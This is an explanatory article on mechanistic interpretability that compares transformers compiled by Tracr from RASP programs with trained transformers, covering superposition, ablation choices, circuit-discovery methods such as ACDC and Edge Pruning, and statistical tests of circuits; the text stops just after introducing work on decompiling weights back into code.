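# How unrealistic compiled transformer representations are compared with trained ones

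## Why interpretability researchers build transformers with known algorithms

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. In a compiled transformer, a compiler computes the weights from a written program, with no training. An ordinary transformer, here called a natural transformer, gets its weights from gradient descent, which adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs fit the training data. Nobody chooses the resulting algorithm or can simply read it off the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover such algorithms by studying the weights and the activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Researchers in this field use compiled transformers as test objects because each one's source program describes what it does.

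### The missing answer key

Suppose a researcher studies a network that sorts numbers and concludes that one component counts, for each number, how many others are smaller. The conclusion may fit every experiment and still be wrong, and the researcher has no independent description of the network to check it against. The ground truth is such a description: the algorithm that a model is known to implement. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares interpretability research without ground truth to inventing a microscope lens with no familiar object to point it at.

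Explanations that looked sound have later needed revision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of small networks trained on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining elements, such as carrying out one reshuffling after another. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm using representation theory, a branch of mathematics. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another based on cosets, which divide a group into equal parts. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both explanations incomplete and offered a broader one that includes both. Careful reverse engineering left room for rival explanations even though the networks were tiny and their tasks exactly defined, which are about the most favourable conditions the field can offer.

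Researchers know which program a compiled model was built from, so if an interpretability method reports a different algorithm, they can at least see the disagreement.

### Transformers, RASP and Tracr

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in many small models, single characters. For each token position it keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it, so the stream works as a shared memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. If *h* is the stream before a layer, then the stream after it is

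*h* + Attn(*h*) + MLP(*h* + Attn(*h*)).

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from the others, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the stream at the query's position. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. Because each component only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the input embedding (the vector that first encodes the token) and the outputs of all the components so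 far, so a researcher can examine each contribution separately.

RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, describes computations on sequences in terms that match the parts of a transformer. Its variables hold one value per position. An elementwise instruction changes each value separately, roughly as an MLP does. For example, multiplying the position numbers of "hello" by three turns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 into 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. A select-aggregate instruction selects a set of positions for each position and averages their values, roughly as an attention head does. If the first two entries of 10, 20, 30 are selected for a position, it receives 15. Tracr, a compiler built by Lindner and colleagues, translates a RASP program into the weights of a standard transformer. It works out which values each variable can take, turns every instruction into an MLP or attention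 block, arranges the blocks in layers and writes out the weight matrices. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, including sorting and checking brackets, though some programs needed small changes.

### Features and the directions that hold them

A feature is a variable that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. In trained networks, the term is still loosely defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and tentatively uses one: a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. In a compiled model there is little ambiguity, because the features are the variables of the program.

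Tracr stores a variable with a fixed set of values as a one-hot encoding. Each possible value has its own dimension, which is 1 if the variable currently has that value and 0 otherwise. A colour that can be red, green or blue takes three dimensions, and green is (0, 1, 0). If the model also stores a size, small or large, Tracr adds two more dimensions, and "green and large" becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 1). The colour and the size occupy orthogonal subspaces, meaning every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other, so a component can overwrite the size without changing the colour.

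A later component reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stream with the feature's direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Perpendicular directions have a dot product of zero, so the size in this example never affects the reading of the colour.

Trained networks are harder to interpret, in part because they can contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features and so fit no short label. Such neurons can arise simply because the features are rotated relative to the neuron axes. For example, if two features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features. The two directions are still perpendicular, so a reader who knows them can recover each feature perfectly. Polysemantic neurons can also arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping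 directions. Rotating the axes cannot separate these features, because there are more features than perpendicular axes.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest instructive case of superposition has three features and a plane to hold them. Elhage and colleagues point out that, when the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. The three directions have length 1 and stand 120 degrees apart:

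- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−1/2, √3/2)
- feature C: (−1/2, −√3/2)

Any two of the three feature vectors have a dot product of −1/2. If only A is active, with strength 1, the stored vector is (1, 0). Reading A correctly gives 1, but reading B or C gives −1/2, although neither is present. These false readings are interference. In general, the reading of each feature equals its true strength minus half the sum of the other two strengths.

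In this case, a ReLU after the reading turns both false values of −1/2 into 0, so all three features have the correct values.

With two features active, the repair is only partial. If A and B both have strength 1, each reads as 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and C reads as −1. The ReLU sets C to 0, but A and B remain at half their true strength. With all three active at strength 1, the directions cancel and the stored vector is (0, 0), the same as when no features are active. Storing three numbers in two dimensions loses the component that the three features have in common.

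How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each of the three features is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. When any feature is active, two or more are active together in about 1 per cent of cases, and representing the third feature causes errors only in those cases. If each feature is active half of the time, the share rises to 57 per cent, and the scheme fails more often than it works.

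Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always present, the networks gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the networks represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they represented all five as a pentagon. Superposition never helps without the ReLU, but the ReLU alone does not remove the positive interference between neighbouring features in a pentagon. The trained networks compensated with a slight negative bias that pushes small false readings below zero.

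The idea that large language models use superposition is popular, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are easy to find, yet they do not prove superposition, as the example of the turned axes above illustrates. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons. Critics who fault compiled models for lacking superposition are therefore comparing them with a plausible but unconfirmed picture of trained transformers.

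### Circuits and ablations

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given computation. Researchers find and test circuits mostly by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with another value and observing the effect on the output. A circuit is necessary if damaging it ruins the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else.

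Researchers have to choose what replaces the original activation. In an imaginary model that adds two digits, one attention head fetches the first digit and writes it to the residual stream as a number. On the input "3 + 4", the head writes 3 and the model outputs 7.

- Zero ablation sets the head's output to 0, and the answer becomes 4.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average over many inputs. If all ten digits are equally common that average is 4.5, and the answer becomes 8.5.
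- An interchange intervention, also known as resample ablation or activation patching, inserts the value that the head had on a second, source input. With "8 + 1" as the source, the head now supplies 8, and the answer becomes 12.

Zero ablation is the simplest of these methods and the hardest to justify. In the adding model, 0 is a legitimate digit, so ablating the head on the input "0 + 4" changes nothing, even though the head is doing its usual work. In another network, 0 might be a value that never occurs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as arbitrary for the model, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) rates interchange interventions the most principled option because they insert a value that the network really produces. They also allow a more specific test. Inserting the head's value from "8 + 1" into the run on "3 + 4" gives 12, which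 is the answer to neither input. A researcher who predicts this beforehand has evidence about what the head carries, not only that it matters.

The three kinds of ablation also differ in what they remove. Zero ablation deletes everything a component supplies, whereas the other two keep whatever is the same for every input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows why this matters with a Tracr model that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each token. Because positions are the same for every input, an interchange intervention on that connection has no effect, and the connection appears to be outside the circuit. Zero ablation removes the positions, and by that test the connection is part of the circuit. The correct circuit therefore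 depends on the kind of ablation, even though the program is fully known. A compiled model provides ground truth about the algorithm, but researchers who want a ground-truth circuit must first decide what counts as removing a component.

The same sensitivity does more harm in naturally trained transformers, because there is no known program to check the scores against. The best-studied circuit in a language model, described by Wang and colleagues in 2023, is the part of GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. In their own test, the circuit alone recovered 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with variations that all looked reasonable. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the typical score well above 100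 per cent, while replacing mean ablation with interchange interventions lowered it.

Later work attributes the problem to the scoring itself. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate circuits from four automatic search methods on four language-model tasks. A standard interchange-based score ranked the worse-behaving candidate higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. The paper attributes such errors to the ablation, because replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the conditions under which the parts inside it operate.

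Because of such difficulties, researchers still need models with known circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests AI agents that write explanations of circuits, using a test set based on InterpBench, a collection of semi-synthetic transformers trained by gradient descent to follow chosen circuits. Lindner and colleagues, who created Tracr, advise treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", since a tool may exploit the tidy layout of a compiled model and fail without it. They add that a sound method might also fail on compiled models because it relies on some property that only natural transformers have.

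## Inside a compiled counting model, compared with trained networks

Lindner and colleagues explain Tracr mainly through one small program, frac_prevs. At every position, it outputs the fraction of the tokens so far that are "x". Miller and colleagues used a model for the same task in their study of ablations. The program has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
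frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line sets is_x to 1 for every "x" and 0 for every other token. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages is_x over the selected positions. Since is_x is always 1 or 0, this average is the fraction of selected tokens that are "x", which is the required output.

### Fourteen dimensions and four layers

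The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of them hold the input:

- six dimensions for the token, as a one-hot encoding of a, b, c, x, a marker for the beginning of the sequence (bos) and a padding symbol
- five dimensions for the position, numbered 0 to 4
- one dimension that always holds 1, which later layers can use as a constant

The remaining two dimensions hold the program's own variables, is_x and frac_prevs. Each is a number stored in a single dimension, because averaging makes sense for numbers but not for categories.

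Tracr counts attention and MLP blocks as separate layers, so this model has four. The architecture always begins with attention, but an MLP has to compute is_x before any attention head can average it, so the first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP writes is_x, and the second attention layer writes frac_prevs. The last MLP also does nothing and is there only because every attention layer comes with an MLP.

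On the input bos, x, a, c, x, the two variables take these values:

| | bos | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x, after the first MLP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs, after the second attention layer | – | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the last position, two of the four tokens are "x" (not counting the marker at the start), so the output is 1/2. Anyone who knows the labels of the 14 dimensions can follow the whole computation by watching one row of numbers change in the second layer and another in the third.

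### How the compiler keeps the model clean

Tracr, DeepMind's compiler, reserves a separate part of the residual stream for every variable, as its documentation explains. This is the most important design choice, and the reservation lasts through all layers. In frac_prevs, the output dimension stays at zero until the third layer, and the dimensions for a, b, c and x keep their contents after the first MLP has read them, although no later layer uses them. At any position, at most five of the 14 dimensions are nonzero: one each for the token, the position and the constant, and two for the variables.

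Separate subspaces also leave most of the weights at zero. An attention head uses one matrix to decide what information it carries from the positions it attends to, and where in the stream it writes that information. For the head that computes frac_prevs, this matrix has 14 × 14 = 196 entries. The head has to read one dimension, is_x, and write to one other, frac_prevs, so the construction calls for a single nonzero entry in 196. A matching matrix decides which positions the head attends to. It needs 16 nonzero entries: 15 for the pairs of positions in which one is the same as or earlier than the other, and one for the bos marker. (Tracr stores each of these matrices as a product of two smaller ones.)

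The MLPs are just as explicit. For a one-hot variable, Tracr can build an MLP that works as a lookup table, storing one output for each possible value. The table for is_x stores 1 for "x" and 0 for everything else. For a function of two such variables, the first layer of the MLP encodes every possible pair of values and the second looks up the output, so two variables with ten values each require 100 pairs. For numerical inputs, Tracr divides the range into buckets around the values that can occur and assigns an output to each bucket.

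The softmax, the function that turns match scores into attention weights, never gives any position a weight of exactly zero. Tracr first gives selected positions a score of 1, unselected positions 0 and the bos marker 1/2. At the token "a" in the example, these scores would produce an output of about 0.41 instead of 1/2, because the head would put some weight on bos and on the later tokens. Tracr therefore multiplies all scores by 100. A selected position then outweighs bos by a factor of *e*⁵⁰ and an unselected position by *e*¹⁰⁰, so the selected positions share practically all the attention equally. The bos marker receives attention only when the program selects nothing else. Lindner and colleagues note that trained transformers sometimes use their first token as a similar default target for attention.

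Finally, Tracr omits layer normalisation. Many transformers use this step to rescale the stream before a layer reads it, subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The step would make the value read for each variable depend on all the others. After the first MLP, the stream contains four ones and ten zeros at an "x", and three ones and eleven zeros at an "a". Normalising would turn the is_x values of 1 and 0 into about 1.58 and −0.52. The average after x, a, c would then be 0.18 instead of 1/3, even if the attention stayed perfect.

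### The limits that Tracr's creators describe

Lindner and colleagues discuss the shortcomings of their models under three headings: expressivity, efficiency and realism.

Expressivity concerns which algorithms the compiler can handle. A RASP program turns an input sequence into one definite output sequence, whereas a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The components of a language model's circuits often just make some tokens more likely and others less likely, and RASP cannot describe such partial evidence. Its selectors are also binary, so they either select a position or leave it out.

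Tracr also rejects selectors that combine two conditions, such as "earlier than this position or equal to this token". The obvious way to compile "or" is to add the scores for the two conditions, which gives 1 to positions that meet one condition and 2 to positions that meet both. Once the scores are multiplied by 100, the positions that meet both conditions take almost all the attention, even though "or" should select the others too. Programmers can avoid the problem by first creating variables for pairs of values, but these require many more dimensions.

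Lindner and colleagues' main complaint about efficiency is the reserved subspaces, because real models use a more compressed representation and probably reuse dimensions for several features. They also consider compiled models unrealistic because the weight matrices are built by hand and the features align with the axes of the residual stream, which lets a reader interpret the model just by looking at its activations. They suggest remedies for all of these problems, such as learning each layer separately or rotating the axes. The fundamental limit, in their view, is that compiled models will always be simpler than real ones, and nobody is likely to compile a complete language model.

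Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) are more critical in *INTERPBENCH*. They object that most weights and activations in Tracr models are zero, that no features are in superposition and that the models use only a small part of their activations for the task. They argue that this threatens any evaluation that relies on such models, because researchers cannot tune a circuit-finding method's built-in assumptions on networks so unlike those it is meant to explain. For instance, a method that favours sparse explanations would be right about frac_prevs for reasons that might not hold in GPT-2.

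How serious these objections are depends on what trained networks look like inside, and the evidence is much stronger for some properties than for others.

### Superposition in trained networks

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer at Anthropic with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. A 256-dimensional space has room for only 256 mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the tokens' directions must overlap. Tracr would reserve 4,096 dimensions for these tokens and another 1,024 for the positions in the model's context.

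Turner and colleagues rewrote their trained model in much this form. They gave every token and position its own dimension, used a separately trained network to split the MLP's activity into 4,096 features, and calculated an explicit weight for each connection. Apart from the error in the feature extraction, the rewritten model computes exactly the same outputs as the original. A trained language model can therefore be laid out this way, but in this case the rewritten version has about 331 million parameters, over 100 times the original's 2.9 million.

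The concepts that a network forms between input and output are harder to assess. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks whose features they had designed. No one has such a list of features for a large language model, so no one can simply count them and compare the number with the available dimensions. Superposition in large language models therefore remains a hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues also point to work that found features arranged in a circle in language models. These features need at least two dimensions, which complicates the picture of one direction per feature.

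The compiler only partly explains the absence of superposition in frac_prevs. The program has two variables of its own and a handful of input values, so even a network trained on this task would have little to put in superposition. Gupta and colleagues did not test feature-extraction methods on their own trained models for a similar reason, since each model performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition.

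### Redundancy and backup components

In frac_prevs, one MLP and one attention head perform the whole computation. If a researcher sets the MLP's output to zero, the head averages zeros, and no other component can supply the missing variable. Removing the two idle layers has no effect. Ablation therefore separates the circuit perfectly from the rest of the model.

The signal is much fainter in the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences with the right name. Gupta and colleagues ran interchange interventions on each component, using 10,000 sentences, and counted how often the model's answer was wrong afterwards. On average, the answer was wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases for components inside the accepted circuit and 0.9 per cent for those outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. The averages leave out the first MLP, for which the figure was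 99.9 per cent. Its status is unclear because Wang and colleagues did not study it when they described the circuit.

The effects are also skewed. Inside the circuit, the median effect was 0.014 and three quarters of the components were at or below 0.024, so a few influential components pull the average up. Outside the circuit, the median was 0.008. A method that ranks components by these effects has to distinguish very small numbers from even smaller ones, whereas in frac_prevs it only has to distinguish nonzero effects from zero.

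Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuit may be more spread out or contain more redundancy. Their measurement cannot show which, because it detects only changes large enough to make the answer wrong. If ten heads each contribute a little to the right name, losing one rarely changes the answer, even if the other nine behave exactly as before.

Studies that ablate one component and measure how others respond provide direct evidence of backup behaviour. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that normally contribute little to predicting the right name, but take over when the heads usually responsible are disabled. *The Hydra Effect* reported a similar response in whole layers, with a later layer partly compensating after one attention layer in a language model was ablated. The behaviour is well documented in the models and tasks studied, but how common it is across the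 computations of a large model and why training produces it remain open questions.

Compilation doesn't require anything like this. Tracr translates each instruction once and is designed to keep a one-to-one match between selectors in the program and attention heads in the model.

### Many tasks in the same weights

Language models perform many tasks with the same parameters. GPT-2 small, for example, completes sentences about shopping trips with the parameters it uses for all other text. For interpretability, it matters whether these tasks share components. *INTERPBENCH* lists as a limitation that each model in its collection contains only one algorithmic circuit, while next-token prediction involves many subtasks.

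According to earlier work cited in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a single weight in an ordinary network can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. An explanation of the weight that fits one kind of text may therefore fail on another. In frac_prevs, by contrast, every nonzero weight serves the same single program, so a tool that finds the important weights cannot pick out weights that belong to another task.

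### Weights that a network merely tolerates

Trained networks also contain connections that serve no purpose, as Turner and colleagues have shown most clearly so far. Their one-layer model has no layer normalisation, so researchers can multiply its matrices to get the direct effect of one token, position or feature on another. They call these products virtual weights. In the compiled model, the matrix that carries is_x to frac_prevs is a product of this kind, with one useful entry and 195 zeros.

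The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in the training data in capitals. The model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN". But the largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to an output token is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any influence this weight has makes the prediction worse. The model gets the word right because its other paths outweigh the error. None of the three paths to the output gives "E" its highest score. Their highest-scoring tokens are " Mrs", "ely" and "ATION", but "E" is the only continuation to which all three give a fairly high score.

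Turner and colleagues attribute the stray weight to a shortage of dimensions. The directions for thousands of tokens have to overlap in the residual stream, so strengthening one connection disturbs others. Training removes the disturbances that seriously hurt performance but puts little pressure on the rest.

They then measured two things about the virtual weights. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. Its helpfulness is how much the loss, or prediction error, rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss), compared with a loss of about 3.33 at the end of training. Removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but the largest weights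 were often neither effective nor helpful. A researcher who looked for large entries in this model, as one can in frac_prevs, would sometimes pick out noise and miss the connections that matter.

Virtual weights are products of matrices and cannot be edited one by one, so the result does not mean that 70 per cent of the model's actual parameters are useless. The remaining 30 per cent are still nearly 100 million connections, and in a random sample of all the virtual weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average. Most of the clutter in this description of the model therefore cannot simply be removed. The loss was also still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have corrected some of the harmful weights. Earlier work at Anthropic on a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, found many virtual weights that went unused over millions of tokens. The researchers suspected interference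 there too, but had no further evidence.

### Could training produce the same layout?

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their compiled models are not necessarily realistic, but write that the weights "could, in principle, be learned". This must be true in a narrow sense, because a compiled model has a standard architecture, apart from the missing layer normalisation, and its weights are one possible setting of the parameters that gradient descent adjusts. Experiments are needed to show whether training ever arrives at anything similar.

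In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pushed transformers strongly toward sparsity. They trained models similar to GPT-2 on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, compared with one in 196 in frac_prevs. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point where a component reads or writes.

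The team then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it when they replaced all other activations with their averages. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The quotation mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

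Their circuit for nested lists closely resembles frac_prevs. The model has to predict whether a list in Python closes with one bracket or two. The circuit first marks every opening bracket. An attention head with nearly constant scores then attends evenly to the text so far, which averages the bracket marks, and writes the result to a single dimension of the residual stream. The compiled algorithm does the same with "x" in place of the opening bracket, detecting each one and then averaging over all tokens so far. A second head turns the average into a yes-or-no decision by comparing it with a fixed score, much as Tracr compares selected positions with the bos marker.

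An average of this kind shrinks as the text gets longer, because the same brackets make up a smaller fraction of the tokens. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that very long nested lists would cause the model to make errors, even with the whole network intact. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This suggests that those models also rely on some form of averaging, although a shared mistake is only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism. So frac_prevs may be a more realistic algorithm than its weights suggest.

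The sparse models shared other properties of compiled models only in part. Some neurons had one meaning across all the training data, but others did not. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread across several components that also did other work. The bracket circuit marks each opening bracket in three dimensions of the residual stream, where Tracr would use one. In a few cases, the researchers removed redundant components by hand and scaled up the remaining ones to compensate. They warn that doing this can hide superposition, though they consider it harmless here. The sparse models also still combine many tasks. The quotation-mark circuit uses only nine of its components' 41 connections, and the researchers counted 283 connections between the bracket circuit's main components and the rest of the network.

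*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. However, Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which circuits from weight-sparse models were compact and easy to understand but did not always reflect what the model computed.

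Sparse training therefore brings gradient descent much closer to the compiled layout, but the researchers imposed the most obvious similarity, the zeros. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. With the size of the network fixed, fewer nonzero weights made the circuits simpler and the predictions worse. Enlarging the network while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. This fits the idea that networks overlap their features for lack of room. The team had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they do not expect such models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. Ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, so it does not favor a less efficient layout just because people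 can read it.

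## What interpretability methods achieve on compiled models

Compiled models should be easy for interpretability tools to analyze because their layout is tidy. Researchers have tested this mostly with programs that search a network for its circuit, and in one case with a neural network trained to translate weights back into code. The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores apply to the methods of that period.

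### Searching for the circuit with ACDC

Circuit discovery is an automatic search for the components or connections that make up a circuit. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a method called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). They had noticed that researchers who found circuits by hand followed much the same routine: choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, divide the network into parts, and ablate connections until only the necessary ones remain. ACDC automates the ablations:

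1. The researcher describes the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and a connection stands for what one component contributes to the input of a later one.
2. The researcher picks inputs that show the behaviour, source inputs that do not, and a threshold.
3. Starting at the output, ACDC ablates one incoming connection and measures how much further this moves the output from that of the full model.
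4. If the increase is below the threshold, ACDC deletes the connection for good. Otherwise it restores the connection.
5. After testing every connection into a component, ACDC moves back towards the input and does the same for earlier components.

The usual measure in step 3 is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Tracr models output numbers or lists instead of probabilities, so Conmy and colleagues used the squared error in the outputs.

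When ACDC runs on frac_prevs with zero ablation, it deletes the connections from the first attention layer and the last MLP to the output, because both components are idle and write nothing, so ablating these connections changes nothing. It keeps the second attention layer's connection to the output because that layer writes the answer. Among that layer's inputs, ACDC keeps the connection that supplies is_x and those that supply the positions. It then reaches the first MLP and keeps the connection that supplies the tokens.

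Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on this model and on a compiled program that reverses a list. The correct circuits have 10 and 15 connections. For comparison, they used circuits that other researchers had found by hand in trained models. Two are in GPT-2 small: the circuit that completes sentences with the right name, and one that continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The third is in a four-layer model that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions. The scores below are AUROCs, which measure how well a method ranks true circuit connections above false ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

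| Circuit | ACDC with interchange interventions | ACDC with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" (compiled) | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| List reversal (compiled) | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Names (GPT-2 small) | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Years (GPT-2 small) | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Python documentation (small trained model) | 0.982 | 0.906 |

With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. Because the weights contain exact zeros, even a tiny threshold removes an unused connection. When Conmy and colleagues split the counting model into single neurons and single dimensions of the residual stream, ACDC again kept only the parts the program uses.

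Interchange interventions did much worse on the compiled models. These interventions miss connections that carry only positions, so Conmy and colleagues gave the source inputs random positions, but the scores remained low. They cite the two tasks as an example of how sensitive such methods are to the choice of ablation and source inputs.

The 0.200 for list reversal looks worse than guessing partly because of how the score was computed. ACDC was run at many thresholds, and the gaps between the results were filled pessimistically. Under that rule, a method that returned only one circuit, containing a fifth of the true connections and no false ones, would also score 0.2.

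The paper also adapts two older pruning methods. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and HISP ranks components by estimated importance. With zero ablation, Subnetwork Probing scored 0.829 on the counting model and 0.801 on list reversal, while HISP scored 0.679 and 0.577. HISP scored the same with interchange interventions, so it beat ACDC's 0.200 on list reversal. However, the paper's main text names ACDC as the best method on that task.

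ACDC is still a standard reference. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a recent review, uses it to explain automated circuit discovery and credits it with rediscovering the complete circuits for names and years. This overstates the result for names. In the run that Conmy and colleagues present most prominently, ACDC found nine attention heads, all correct and together sufficient for the task, but the circuit found by hand has 26.

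### Edge Pruning on the same two programs

ACDC tests connections one at a time, which is slow in large models and can miss interactions between them. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) proposes optimising all the connections together. The method freezes the model's weights and gives every connection a number between 0 and 1. A connection at 1 carries its normal signal, one at 0 carries the signal from a source input, and one in between carries a mixture of the two. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards 0. Finally, the method rounds each number to 0 or 1, and the connections at 1 form the circuit.

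Edge Pruning recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. However, Bhaskar and colleagues used zero ablation for these tests, following Conmy and colleagues, but interchange interventions for GPT-2. The tests on compiled models therefore did not evaluate the version of the method used on trained models.

They also chose the settings separately for each program. The counting model took 720 training steps. List reversal was harder to tune because the penalty easily became too weak or too strong. They solved this by raising the number of steps to 6,000. For GPT-2, there is no known correct answer to guide such tuning.

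The two small programs are also too easy to distinguish between good methods. ACDC and Edge Pruning both score perfectly on them, but their results differ widely on GPT-2. On the names task, with 200 examples and about 3.4 per cent of the connections kept, Edge Pruning's circuits had a KL divergence from the full model of 0.25, compared with 0.92 for ACDC's.

GPT-2 may have no unique correct circuit to recover for a given task. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points on each of three GPT-2 tasks. The circuits matched the full model about equally well, but any two typically shared only 50 to 70 per cent of their combined connections. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components are vital and others redundant.

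### Testing whether a circuit deserves the name

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked how well known circuits fit the idea behind the search, namely that a small part of a network carries out each task. They turned this idea into three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. The test tolerates a rate between 40 and 60 per cent.
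- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the performance of the full model.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter. To judge this, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and compare the effect of removing a real connection with the effect of removing an added one.

They applied the tests to the circuits in Conmy and colleagues' comparison and to the induction circuit in a two-layer trained model. This circuit continues repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

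| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass by design | pass | pass |
| Induction (two-layer model) | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation (four-layer model) | fail | fail | unclear |
| Names (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |
| Years (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, while the two GPT-2 circuits passed none. The trained circuits were far from equivalent to their models. The names circuit outperformed GPT-2 on 24 per cent of inputs, and the other three outperformed their models on 3 to 10 per cent. It is unclear whether the Python circuit is minimal, because Shi and colleagues list it as minimal in their main results but report in an appendix that fewer than half of its connections matter significantly more than random ones.

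In GPT-2, Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the years circuit and about a fifth of those in the names circuit with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model, so neither circuit was minimal.

Two milder tests compare a circuit with random ones. All four trained circuits did well against random circuits of moderate size. The names and years circuits matched GPT-2 better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of its connections. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing the same number of connections from the rest of the model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

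These results measure the gap between compiled and natural models but do not explain it. The strict tests check for idealized properties that Tracr builds into its models, so compiled circuits unsurprisingly pass. Shi and colleagues use that result mainly as evidence that their tests work. Researchers identified the trained circuits by hand and may have included useless connections or missed important ones. A failed test may therefore mean that the circuit diagram is inaccurate, that the network spreads its work widely, or both.

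### Translating weights back into code

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter but not what they compute. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) tried to recover the program itself by training a neural network to generate a compiled model's RASP code from its weights.

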